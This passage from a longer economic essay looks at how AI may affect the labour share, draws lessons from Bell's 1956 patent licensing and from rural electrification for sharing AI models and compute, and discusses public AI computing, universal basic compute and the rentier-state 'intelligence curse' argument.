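On these figures the labour share was 61 per cent in 1770, 56 per cent in 1800 and 59 per cent in 1840. Profits still grew from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 per cent to 8.5 per cent. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich. Allen had anticipated part of the objection by calculating the labour share in the prices of the time, and he still found a fall, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But he relied on older estimates of national income, and Crafts's newer ones are probably better.

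Living standards therefore still grew slowly when measured with the price index most specialists prefer, though the gap between wages and output is smaller than Allen reported. The large fall in the labour share is much more doubtful. Nobody disputes that the number of handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to 3,000 in 1862, or that average wages recovered too late for most of them.

### If machines can replace nearly all labour

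The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, after hearing the weavers' complaints, he wrote that if machines could do all the work that people do, "there would be no demand for labor". Britain's machines never came close to doing all that work, which is the main reason its recovery may be a poor guide to AI.

In Allen's model, the pause ended because new capital needed workers to go with it. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is below 1, and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. Allen's estimate for capital and labour in Britain was 0.2. An AI system that can do a whole job by itself would have a far higher elasticity. Reinvested profits, which ended Britain's pause, would then buy more replacements for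 workers, and the labour share would keep falling. Governments that rely on taxing wages would also lose revenue.

Wages could still rise while labour's share of income falls. The same paper finds that it takes a higher elasticity for AI to reduce wages than to reduce the labour share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way and estimates that further automation would raise average wages. It notes, however, that a falling labour share increases inequality, because a minority own most of the capital.

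That optimism may not hold as automation nears completion. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they gather data. In its model, if people cannot easily substitute the products of one task for those of another, wages eventually level off, however far automation goes. Pascual Restrepo reached a similar result in 2025. This would be a permanent Engels' pause. If output per worker grew by 3 per cent a year while wages stayed flat, the labour share would halve about every 23 years.

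Crafts thinks economists should stop using industrial Britain as a precedent for AI, because its productivity grew too slowly. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) likewise estimates that productivity grew by only 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Such slow growth makes Britain weaker evidence both that AI will repeat Engels' pause and that wages will then catch up, as they did there.

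Acemoglu and Johnson recommend developing AI that gives people new tasks and better information instead of replacing them. This remedy suits AI that remains worse than people at some valuable work. General-purpose AI in Russell's sense could learn the new tasks too, so people would keep only the work that customers want a human to do, such as some kinds of care. Workers would also find it harder to keep their bargaining power, because a strike does little harm to an employer who doesn't need their labour.

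## Forced licensing of the Bell System's patents in 1956

In January 1956 the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T), a private monopoly, settled a United States government antitrust suit by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 inventions free to almost anyone who asked. Lawyers call this *compulsory licensing*. Economists have since measured what other inventors did with the patents.

### AT&T and the suit against it

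AT&T headed the Bell System, a group of companies that owned or controlled 85 per cent of American facilities for local telephone calls and 98 per cent of those for long-distance calls, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The Bell System's local companies bought all their equipment from an AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, so it made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. Western Electric's designs came from Bell Laboratories, whose researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell and made up about 1 per cent of all American scientists and engineers.

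Bell Labs did basic science and wartime work on radar, so over half of Bell's patents had their main use outside telecommunications. A federal investigation in 1934 reported that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions.

In January 1949 the government accused AT&T of shutting rivals out of the equipment market through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. Bell had allegedly refused to license its basic vacuum tube patents to telegraph companies, which needed them to compete with the telephone. The government wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three competing firms. It also wanted Bell to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents for reasonable royalties.

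Only the licensing survived into the final settlement. The Department of Defense relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied hard for the company. President Eisenhower's attorney general then invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. Its shares gained about 11 per cent relative to other large companies around the time these talks began, and barely moved in response to the final settlement. Investors seem to have thought AT&T would lose little by licensing its patents in exchange for keeping Western Electric. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) that the case was settled without the court hearing testimony or deciding any question of fact.

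Under the consent decree of 24 January 1956, Bell had to license all its existing patents without charge and its later ones for a reasonable fee. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. They excluded only General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged licences with Bell. The decree also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications but left its telephone monopoly intact. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit and ineffective" as an antitrust measure.

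### The transistor, licensed four years earlier

Bell had already begun to share its most important invention, the transistor. In April 1952 it invited more than 100 people from about 40 companies to a nine-day course on making transistors. Over 30 companies then bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power during the antitrust suit, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. Sony, then a struggling young firm, was an early licensee, and its pocket transistor radio later sold over 1.5 million units.

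After 1952, other companies' patents cited Bell's transistor patents about 135 per cent more often than Nagler and colleagues expected from similar patents. No ordinary patent is a close match for the transistor, but they got a similar result when they compared different groups of inventors citing the same Bell patents. They can't tell whether licensing led to additional inventions or only made the same inventions happen sooner.

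Citations from firms that had attended Bell's courses rose about sevenfold, while those from other firms doubled. Some of this difference must reflect which firms chose to attend, or which ones Bell invited. But patents often leave out practical details engineers need, and Bell taught these in person and in a set of books nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Firms that had not attended still produced about two-thirds of the additional citations. When the 1956 decree cut the royalty to zero, citations did not rise further. Bell was charging only about 2 per cent of a transistor's selling price by then, so the right to a licence and the knowledge to use it probably mattered more than the fee.

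### What inventors did with the other patents

A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if those are free to use, so Watzinger and colleagues used citations to count the inventions that followed from Bell's. They took patents Bell obtained before the suit began in 1949, so that the suit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents from other owners that were published in the same year, belonged to the same technical class, and had the same number of citations before the suit.

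From 1949 to 1954 other companies cited both groups of patents at nearly the same rate. In 1955, when they could already expect a settlement, they began to cite Bell's patents more. The average Bell patent received 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the estimated 0.115 it would have received without the decree. Over six years and all 7,820 patents, that is about 940 extra citations. The gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Nagler and colleagues later repeated the calculation without the transistor patents, counting from 1956, and their figures also imply a rise of about 17 per cent.

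Small newcomers responded most. Companies and individual inventors who had few patents, and had filed their first within the past ten years, increased their citations to Bell's patents by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for everyone else. They produced some 70 per cent of the increase, although they accounted for only a third of all citations to those patents. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange, which start-ups could not do.

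A boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the rise, because General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT would have shared in it. Their access to Bell's patents did not change, and they cited those patents no more than before. The increase also did not come from researchers who left Bell to join or found other companies, such as William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors. Former Bell inventors and their collaborators cited its patents less after the decree.

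The effect of the free licences is harder to separate from that of the ban on Bell entering other industries. A start-up making electronic instruments could now use Bell's patents for free, and it knew Bell would never compete with it. The four large companies also benefited from the ban and did not change their behaviour, but they had less to fear from Bell than a start-up did.

The economic value of the additional patents is also uncertain. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports an estimate of up to $5.8 billion, which is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without the decree. Citation counts also don't measure who earned the money or whether customers paid lower prices, so the study is better evidence on access to technology than on income from it.

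### Why telephones gained nothing

About 42 per cent of the licensed patents concerned telephones and telegraphs, the industry that the suit was meant to open to competition, but almost all the additional citations came from other fields, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. A manufacturer could copy Bell's telephone designs for free after 1956, but it had hardly anyone to sell to, because Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other firms. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market.

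The government sued again in 1974 and broke up the Bell System in 1984. The local telephone companies became independent, had to give every long-distance carrier equal access, and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) compared telecommunications with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active, and found that the breakup raised American patenting in telecommunications by 19 per cent, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent. Inventors in this industry did respond once they could reach customers, but an earlier breakup might not have had the same effect, because the technology of 1956 was very different.

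### Whether forced sharing discouraged invention

Bell did not cut its research much after the forced licensing, although critics of such licensing usually object that companies will spend less on research if a government may give away the results. Bell built on its own older patents slightly less often, but this decline was less than a third as large as the increase in other companies' use of them. Its total patenting fell only slightly below what Watzinger and colleagues would have expected from the growth of other firms in the same fields. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Bell's research did shift towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

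But Bell was an unusual company. Regulators set its telephone prices to cover its costs and a return on its investment, so customers paid for much of its research whether or not the patents earned anything. The decree also let Bell charge for future inventions. Bell cared enough about that income to begin delaying its pending patents in 1955, so that they would be issued after the cut-off date and escape the free licences. Watzinger and colleagues write that it would be surprising if Bell's mild reaction were the norm.

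An older case involved ordinary commercial firms. During the First World War the United States confiscated 4,706 German-owned American patents, and it later licensed 1,246 of them to American companies, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, estimate that the licensing increased American invention in chemistry by 20 per cent. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that it was also associated with a 28 per cent increase in invention in Germany. German firms may have worked harder because they faced new competitors. But they had lost only their American patents, and they could reasonably regard the seizure as a consequence of war that would not recur. Neither case tests what companies do when they expect to lose every future invention.

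### What an equivalent order would cover for AI

Bell's patents were easy to share. The government had already published a description of each invention, so the decree only had to stop Bell from charging other companies to use it or suing them for doing so. Any number of companies could use the same invention at once. An AI company's most valuable assets would be harder to share because most of them are secret or scarce.

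A model's weights, its trained parameters, cost almost nothing to copy. But they are secret, so the developer would have to hand over the files, and no court could reliably recall them if they turned out to be dangerous. A milder order would let the developer keep the weights on its own computers but require it to sell access to everyone on equal terms. Korinek and Vipra's idea of giving outsiders quick access to the leading labs' best tools could work this way. The developer could still block misuse, but it would also still decide who gets access, and a regulator would have to judge whether each refusal was about safety or about competition.

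Training methods are harder to transfer than weights. Much of the knowledge is in internal code and employees' heads, and no public register lists it, so a court would struggle to tell whether a company had left out something important. The transistor courses worked partly because Bell wanted its licensees to succeed, and a company sharing its methods unwillingly would teach them poorly. Forced disclosure would also harm the owner more than a patent licence does, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public.

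Courts have already ordered companies to share data. The American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine. Google appealed. A similar order for AI could cover records of how people use a chatbot, but these contain private conversations and, if Goldstein and Salib are right, matter less than good practice problems. An AI company can't license much of its other training data, because it belongs to authors and publishers.

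Compute is different because two companies can't use the same chip at the same moment. If the owner of 100,000 chips had to rent 50,000 of them to rivals, it would have 50,000 left. An order could change who gets the chips and at what price, but it would not create more chips.

Timing is another difficulty. The Bell patents had on average more than seven years left to run in 1956. On the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, AI models become cheap to match much faster than that, so a decree limited to existing models would soon be worth little. A decree that covered new models from the day of release would be worth much more, but unlike the Bell decree, it would take away the income that pays for training the next model. Delaying the free licence by a year or two would protect more of that income but give rivals less.

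Even free access to the newest weights might fail, as the patent licensing did in telephones, if a few companies controlled the cloud services and office software through which customers get their AI. Narechania and Sitaraman, the legal scholars who called parts of the AI supply chain monopolistic, propose rules from railway and public utility regulation, such as requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms and barring a company from owning both one layer of the industry and the next. A strict separation of cloud computing from model development would force Alphabet to choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models. It could also make AI development more expensive, because Alphabet can now pay for training out of its other profits, while an independent lab has to raise the money from investors.

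## Public provision of electricity and of AI computing

After 1956, manufacturers could use Bell's telephone patents for free but still could not reach customers. Twenty years earlier, American farmers had wanted electricity but no supplier would serve them, so the federal government lent them money to build power lines that they would own. Some governments now provide computing for AI, hoping to widen access in a similar way, though on a far smaller scale.

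### Why private utilities left farms without power

*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that by 1930 almost every large American town had electricity, but only 10 per cent of farms did. More than half of city homes already had electric light in the 1920s, according to *Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941*. In 1935 about nine in ten rural homes were still without it.

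Farms were expensive to supply with electricity because they were far apart. A mile of rural line cost about $2,000, and a typical project needed 250 miles to connect 800 customers, or about three customers a mile. The lines alone would have cost $500,000. A utility that borrowed this sum at 6 per cent for 25 years would have needed about $4 a month from every customer to repay the loan, before it charged for any electricity. Few farm families could pay that during the Depression.

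The utilities therefore had an ordinary commercial reason not to build, but some also tried to stop farmers from building for themselves. They sent representatives to local meetings to ask alarming questions about what would happen to members if a cooperative went bankrupt, though a member could lose only the $5 joining fee. Kitchens and Fishback report that this scare delayed or prevented some cooperatives.

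### Loans, cooperatives and cheaper lines

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935. It offered 25-year loans at about 3 per cent interest, half the usual rate, and five-year loans for wiring houses. Most private utilities did not apply, because the REA insisted on low prices for customers. About 90 per cent of the money went to cooperatives, non-profit companies owned by the people they served.

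A group of farmers that wanted a loan had to map the route, get permission to cross people's land and find someone to sell them power wholesale. The REA helped with nearly all of this. It provided engineers and lawyers, trained managers and bookkeepers, and wrote a model law on electric cooperatives that 23 states had passed by 1940.

Its engineers also doubled the distance between poles, left out bulky hardware and had crews build in assembly-line fashion, which cut the cost of a mile of line to $850 by 1938. MinnPost (2017) puts the cost at $600 a mile in 1939. The typical loan was $230,000 at 3 per cent interest, and each of the 800 customers had to contribute only $1.36 a month to repay it, instead of $4. Cheaper construction accounts for more of that saving than cheap credit does.

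The cooperatives still depended on other companies for the electricity itself, which made up about three-quarters of their payments. The REA refused to finance a project if the wholesale price was too high, and it wrote standard contracts to exclude unfavourable terms. If nobody would sell at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the REA could lend the cooperative money for a diesel generator. Such plants took only 3.7 per cent of its lending, but the possibility of building one probably helped cooperatives bargain.

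By 1940 the Rural Electrification Administration had financed over 250,000 miles of line and connected 956,000 farms, more than all the farms that had electricity when the agency began. By 1950 over 90 per cent of American farms had power.

### What electricity did for farms, and who had to wait

The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) estimated that a family of five could save more than 300 hours a year by pumping water instead of carrying it. Electric coolers kept milk from spoiling, and farmers raised more chicks in heated coops. The REA was promoting electricity and had reason to choose flattering examples, so Kitchens and Fishback looked for effects in census data.

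They studied 1,377 mostly rural counties and compared changes over the 1930s in those that received more or less REA money per farm. They allowed for the counties' earlier economic conditions, their distance from power plants and transmission lines, and the money they received from other New Deal programmes. The average loan in counties that received one was $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars. It raised the value of farm output by about 5.4 per cent, though that value still fell by 5 per cent over the decade in counties with loans. Land and buildings also kept more of their value. Infant mortality fell by 29 per cent, and the loans account for about an eighth of the fall. Shops and factories gained little.

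The REA lent where it expected repayment, so the counties that received loans might have done better even without them. Distance from the grid explains only 3 per cent of the variation in lending, and other differences, such as how well local farmers were organised, could explain much of the rest. Kitchens and Fishback checked whether the later loans predicted changes in the counties during the 1920s, before the REA existed, and found that they did not. This is reassuring, but the test could not detect differences that emerged only during the Depression.

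Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, followed counties from 1930 to 1960 as large power plants opened nearer to them. Utilities had limited choice over where to put these plants, and the openings had little to do with conditions in the surrounding countryside, so this comparison depends less on which farmers were keen to organise. In the short run, farm employment, farm population and rural property values rose, while the rest of the local economy changed little. Counties that got power early kept growing faster for decades after the others had it too. Lewis and Severnini conclude that the benefits exceeded the costs even in thinly populated areas. They had earlier estimated that access added roughly $50,000 to the value of a farm in 1990 dollars, while a mile of line cost $7,200 to $16,000.

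The Rural Electrification Administration's (REA) loans cost taxpayers little. Kitchens and Fishback calculate that the low interest rate was worth 18 to 26 per cent of the value of the loans when the REA made them, but borrowers repaid almost everything. At the end of 1942, fewer than 1 per cent of borrowers were behind on principal, and more than a third of the loans were already paid off.

Because the REA insisted on repayment, it favoured projects near the existing grid and turned down those that could not cover their costs, so the most isolated farms got electricity last. In Minnesota, according to MinnPost, only 30 per cent of farms had electricity in 1940, but almost 80 per cent did five years later. Tenants needed a landlord who would allow or pay for wiring, and about four in ten American farmers were tenants in 1935.

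Tenants could also lose part of the benefit after they were connected if landlords raised the rent. In Kitchens and Fishback's model, electricity raises a farm's profit through higher productivity and cheaper energy, but reduces it through higher wages and land costs. The study found higher land values and no significant change in population, which suggests that landowners received a good part of the gain.

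### Public AI computing in late 2026

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the largest public effort in the United States to widen access to AI computing. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives researchers and teachers time on computers owned by federal agencies, universities and companies. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the pilot relied heavily on existing machines and donations instead.

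The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, and that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs. By comparison, Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) lent 0.3 per cent of GDP from 1935 to 1939. The same share of American GDP today would be about $90 billion.

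One donation gives an idea of NAIRR's capacity. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park gave a million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, equivalent to 114 chips running day and night for a year. If all 900 teams had shared the hours equally, each could have used one chip for about 46 days. This is enough for many scientific projects, but a leading lab uses far more to train a single model.

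California's CalCompute exists only in law, with no machines or users. A 2025 statute calls for a state-owned public cloud, hosted by the University of California if possible. According to the text published by CounselStack, a 14-member consortium must design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but the section takes effect only when the legislature funds it. In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still asking for that money. In May the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) listed five items for the agency responsible, none for CalCompute, though funding could come through another part of the budget.

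KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges have asked for $21 million to develop their own AI network, about $10 for each of their roughly two million students. The same month, the University of California signed another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT.

Switzerland has gone further and trained a public model. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Unlike most developers of open-weight models, they published the training code and documented the data as well as releasing the weights. They trained Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on up to 4,096 chips of the centre's Alps supercomputer. The wider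 Swiss programme behind it had about 20 million francs and over 10 million chip-hours. Businesses can use the model through Swisscom, a telecommunications company that is mostly state-owned.

The European Union has the biggest plans for public AI computing. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which offer researchers and small companies time on public supercomputers, usually with technical help. One of them uses JUPITER, a €500 million machine in Germany with about 24,000 AI chips. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund, with private investors paying much of the cost. It received 76 proposals for them in 2025.

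The table compares these systems with Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. The systems use different types of chips, so the comparison is approximate.

| Computing | AI chips | Time to supply a million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR, spread over a year | 114 | 1 year |
| Alps, Switzerland | about 10,750 | 4 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 42 hours |
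| One planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | 10 hours |
| Colossus, as of 2025 | about 200,000 | 5 hours |

### A right to AI, or a share of the computers

Most of these programmes serve researchers and companies, but OpenAI has proposed a "Right to AI" for everyone. Lehane (2025), its head of policy, compares AI to clean water and electricity in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, and argues that nobody should be shut out of modern life because they cannot pay. The right would include free and useful AI tools, lessons in using them, safety testing, and the freedom to move one's data to another provider, but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". In April 2026 OpenAI published further ideas, including a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026).

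A legal right requires somebody with a duty to fulfil it, and Lehane does not settle who that would be. He points out that most of OpenAI's users already pay nothing. But a company can shrink a free service or fill it with advertisements at any time, whereas an electricity utility with a legal duty to serve cannot drop a customer in favour of a more profitable one.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested *universal basic compute* in May 2024 as a possible alternative to universal basic income. TechSpot quotes him imagining that "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. In 2025 he described a worldwide version in which each person would receive an equal allotment of tokens. According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he suggested a trillion tokens for each of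 eight billion people.

Dividing up a real data centre gives a much smaller allotment. Suppose the American government took over one with 200,000 chips, the size of Colossus in 2025, and shared its time equally among 340 million people:

200,000 chips × 8,760 hours ÷ 340 million people ≈ 5.2 chip-hours each a year.

If a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second when it serves many users at once, each person gets about 18.5 million tokens a year, or 50,000 a day. That is ample for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, but very little for someone who wants AI agents to run a business. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest user uses about 100 billion tokens a month. At that rate, a citizen's yearly allotment would last eight minutes. If chips rent for $3 an hour, the yearly allotment would sell for about $15.

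Altman's trillion tokens would last that heaviest user ten months. At the price OpenAI charged for input to GPT-5 in 2025, they would cost $1.25 million. Giving a trillion tokens to each of eight billion people would cost $10 quadrillion, or thirteen times the yearly world output that Russell hopes general-purpose AI will make possible. Altman was thinking aloud, and prices are falling. But a fall large enough to make the gift affordable would also reduce what people could sell it for, and if prices fell by a factor of 100,000, a trillion tokens would sell for $12.50.

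It therefore matters whether people receive a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the world's computing. A share grows with total capacity, and it is worth the most when computing is scarce and its owners collect large rents. If a shortage raised the rental price from $3 an hour to $30, the American allotment would be worth about $155 instead of $15, and citizens would receive part of a gain that would otherwise go to the owners of data centres.

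### Whether public systems can keep up

Critics of public AI can point to Apertus. In its developers' own tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the larger version scored about the same as a Meta model of equal size that was already more than a year old. The best open-weight models from Chinese companies have since moved well ahead. A government that buys chips through annual budgets and public tenders will find it hard to match companies that order hundreds of thousands of them at a time.

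A public service can, however, run the best open-weight model available on chips it buys instead of training its own, which keeps it months rather than years behind the best commercial products. It can also train a model later than the leaders, when matching them has become much cheaper, as Goldstein and Salib point out. And public money can support work with little commercial value, such as building a model that writes good Romansh or publishing all the details that outside researchers need to study how a model acquired its knowledge.

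The harm from the delay depends on what people use AI for. Public provision at a modest standard works well for health advice, education and translation. A child with a good free tutor, for example, learns just as much even if a richer child has a better one. Public provision offers less protection in lawsuits, financial markets and other contests where people benefit from having better AI than their rivals. Someone with a free AI lawyer may lose in court to an opponent whose AI is a year more advanced.

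### When the subsidy goes to the suppliers

Public computing can also enrich the companies whose power it is supposed to offset. If a government spends $1 billion on a data centre and half of that money goes on NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA makes about $280 million in profit at its recent margin of 56 per cent.

A related concern about donations is that researchers who learn to work with a company's products for free may later buy them. Government Executive (2026) names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among NAIRR's private partners. When the pilot began, NVIDIA pledged technology worth $30 million, which is about its current hourly profit.

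OpenAI's proposals invite the same suspicion. Lehane asks governments to adopt AI throughout their services, open up their data and speed up planning decisions for power plants and data centres, all of which would help OpenAI's business. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI published its April paper while facing growing competition and preparing to sell shares. Electric companies would also have profited from a right to electricity. OpenAI's commercial interest is a good reason to read its proposals carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

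The REA faced a similar dependence on suppliers, since its cooperatives bought most of their power from others. But the agency bargained on behalf of hundreds of cooperatives, set a maximum price and had diesel generators as a credible alternative. A public buyer of AI chips can do some of this. Finland's LUMI supercomputer, which the EU helped to finance, uses chips from NVIDIA's rival AMD. A government could also require its software to run on more than one make of chip, so that it can switch suppliers later. But an advanced AI chip factory is harder for a government to build than a diesel generator was for a cooperative to install, so a government's threat to do without NVIDIA is weaker.

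### Access without income

Electricity did not make everyone who received it richer. Masselus and colleagues (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda for up to ten years after the national grid reached them. Almost half of the households were still unconnected, and those with power used little of it, owned few appliances and did not increase their use over time. Auth reports in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact* that India's national programme had no major effect on economic growth between 2005 and 2014, and that an experiment in Kenya found no meaningful gains 5 to 15 months after connection.

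Auth replies that such studies end too early, and cites the American counties that kept growing faster for decades. This is a fair answer to the Kenyan study but a weaker one to the Rwandan study, which covered ten years. A more likely reason for the difference is that American farmers could use power profitably. They had cows to milk, crops to irrigate, customers in the cities and, often, credit to buy equipment. Similarly, an AI system is worth more to someone who owns a business than to someone whose only asset was the job the system now does.

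An unemployed person who could sell their allotment of computing time could use the money to buy food, though $15 a year would not buy much. Many people who need cash would sell to whoever pays most, probably the large AI companies, which would then control the same computers as before. The sellers would have been paid, but the scheme would have failed to spread control over AI.

Another difficulty is who supplies the allotment. Weeks warns in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that credits issued by private companies could make people dependent on those companies instead of giving them rights as citizens. If OpenAI issued the tokens, it could change what they buy. A public body that owned the data centres, or had a legal claim on part of their capacity, would be harder to overrule.

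Altman now puts more emphasis on ownership. In April 2026 he said he believed less in universal basic income than he once had. Weeks quotes him as favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Shares would have an advantage over tokens because their holders would profit from everything an AI company sells and would not have to find a buyer for computing time every month.

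## Oil states and the fear that governments will stop needing workers

Any plan to give people AI shares, money or computing time needs a government willing to set it up and keep it going. Russell does not explain why the people who hold the gains would agree to share them. One answer is that they share when others can force them to, as workers can by striking and voters can by removing a government. Some writers fear that AI will take away this leverage when people most need it. Much of their evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

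### How oil money weakens taxpayers

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets much of its income from rents that foreigners pay, usually for oil, instead of from taxing its own people. The *resource curse* is the claim that such wealth makes a country poorer or worse governed. Suppose a government needs $10 billion a year and raises all of it by taxing wages. Strikes that cut wages by a fifth would cost it $2 billion. If $9 billion came from oil instead, the same strikes would cost it only $200 million, so it would have less reason to give in to the strikers.

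*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) described three ways oil could keep a government undemocratic. In the *rentier effect*, low taxes and generous spending give people less reason to demand a say in government, and the government may also use its money to keep independent groups from forming. In the *repression effect*, the government spends its oil money on soldiers and police, as the Republic of Congo did during its 1990s oil boom. In the *modernisation effect*, a country grows rich without the schooling and skilled jobs that help people elsewhere organise and bargain.

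The evidence on taxation is mixed. When Jordan's income from foreign aid and workers abroad fell in the 1980s, its people pressed harder for representation. But the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts without leading to demands for democracy.

### Whether oil really hinders democracy

Ross tested the claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. He estimated how that percentage related to the score five years later, allowing for the country's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. Each extra percentage point of fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For Nigeria and Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP in the 1990s, that amounts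 to a score 1.6 points lower. By Ross's estimates, a country's income would have to be more than five times as high to offset that difference.

But countries differ in many ways that a researcher can't measure. A stricter method, called *fixed effects*, removes lasting differences by looking at how each country changes over time. When Ross tried it, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

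Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used this method on data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. They argued that earlier researchers had overlooked other causes or confused cause with effect. For example, a dictator who ruins every other industry leaves a country dependent on oil, but the dictatorship came first. They also traced the history of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and judged that resources had helped or made no difference to 45 of them and had possibly harmed the other eight.

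Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. They found no strong link between oil and dictatorship before the 1970s, but a pronounced one from about 1980, even with fixed effects. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil and gas per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of these producers. Only four countries had produced that much by 1949, so there was very little oil production during most of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo studied.

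Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who collected the oil money. A few foreign companies kept most of the rents until governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better contracts on the companies, mostly in the 1970s. They also object to how Haber and Menaldo counted the 53 countries. Many of these became more democratic, but they should be compared with countries without oil, which made much more progress.

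Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy. On balance, government oil revenue probably helps existing dictatorships survive, but the evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker.

If Andersen and Ross are right that it matters who collects the money, AI in 2026 resembles oil before the 1970s, in that private companies receive most of the income and governments still depend on ordinary taxpayers. A government that nationalised AI could become less answerable to its citizens, unless the law sent the money straight to them.

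### The intelligence curse, premise by premise

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that general-purpose AI could give every government and large company the incentives of a rentier state.

Drago and Laine start from the premise that AI will replace labour. They expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff, then to dismiss increasingly senior employees, and in some cases to end with no human employees. They imagine a system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the person costs. A company that refused to use it would lose business to rivals that did. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and slow progress in robotics could delay the replacement of workers.

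The next premise is that if few people earn wages, governments must get their money from the companies that own or use AI. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when other governments' revenues start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

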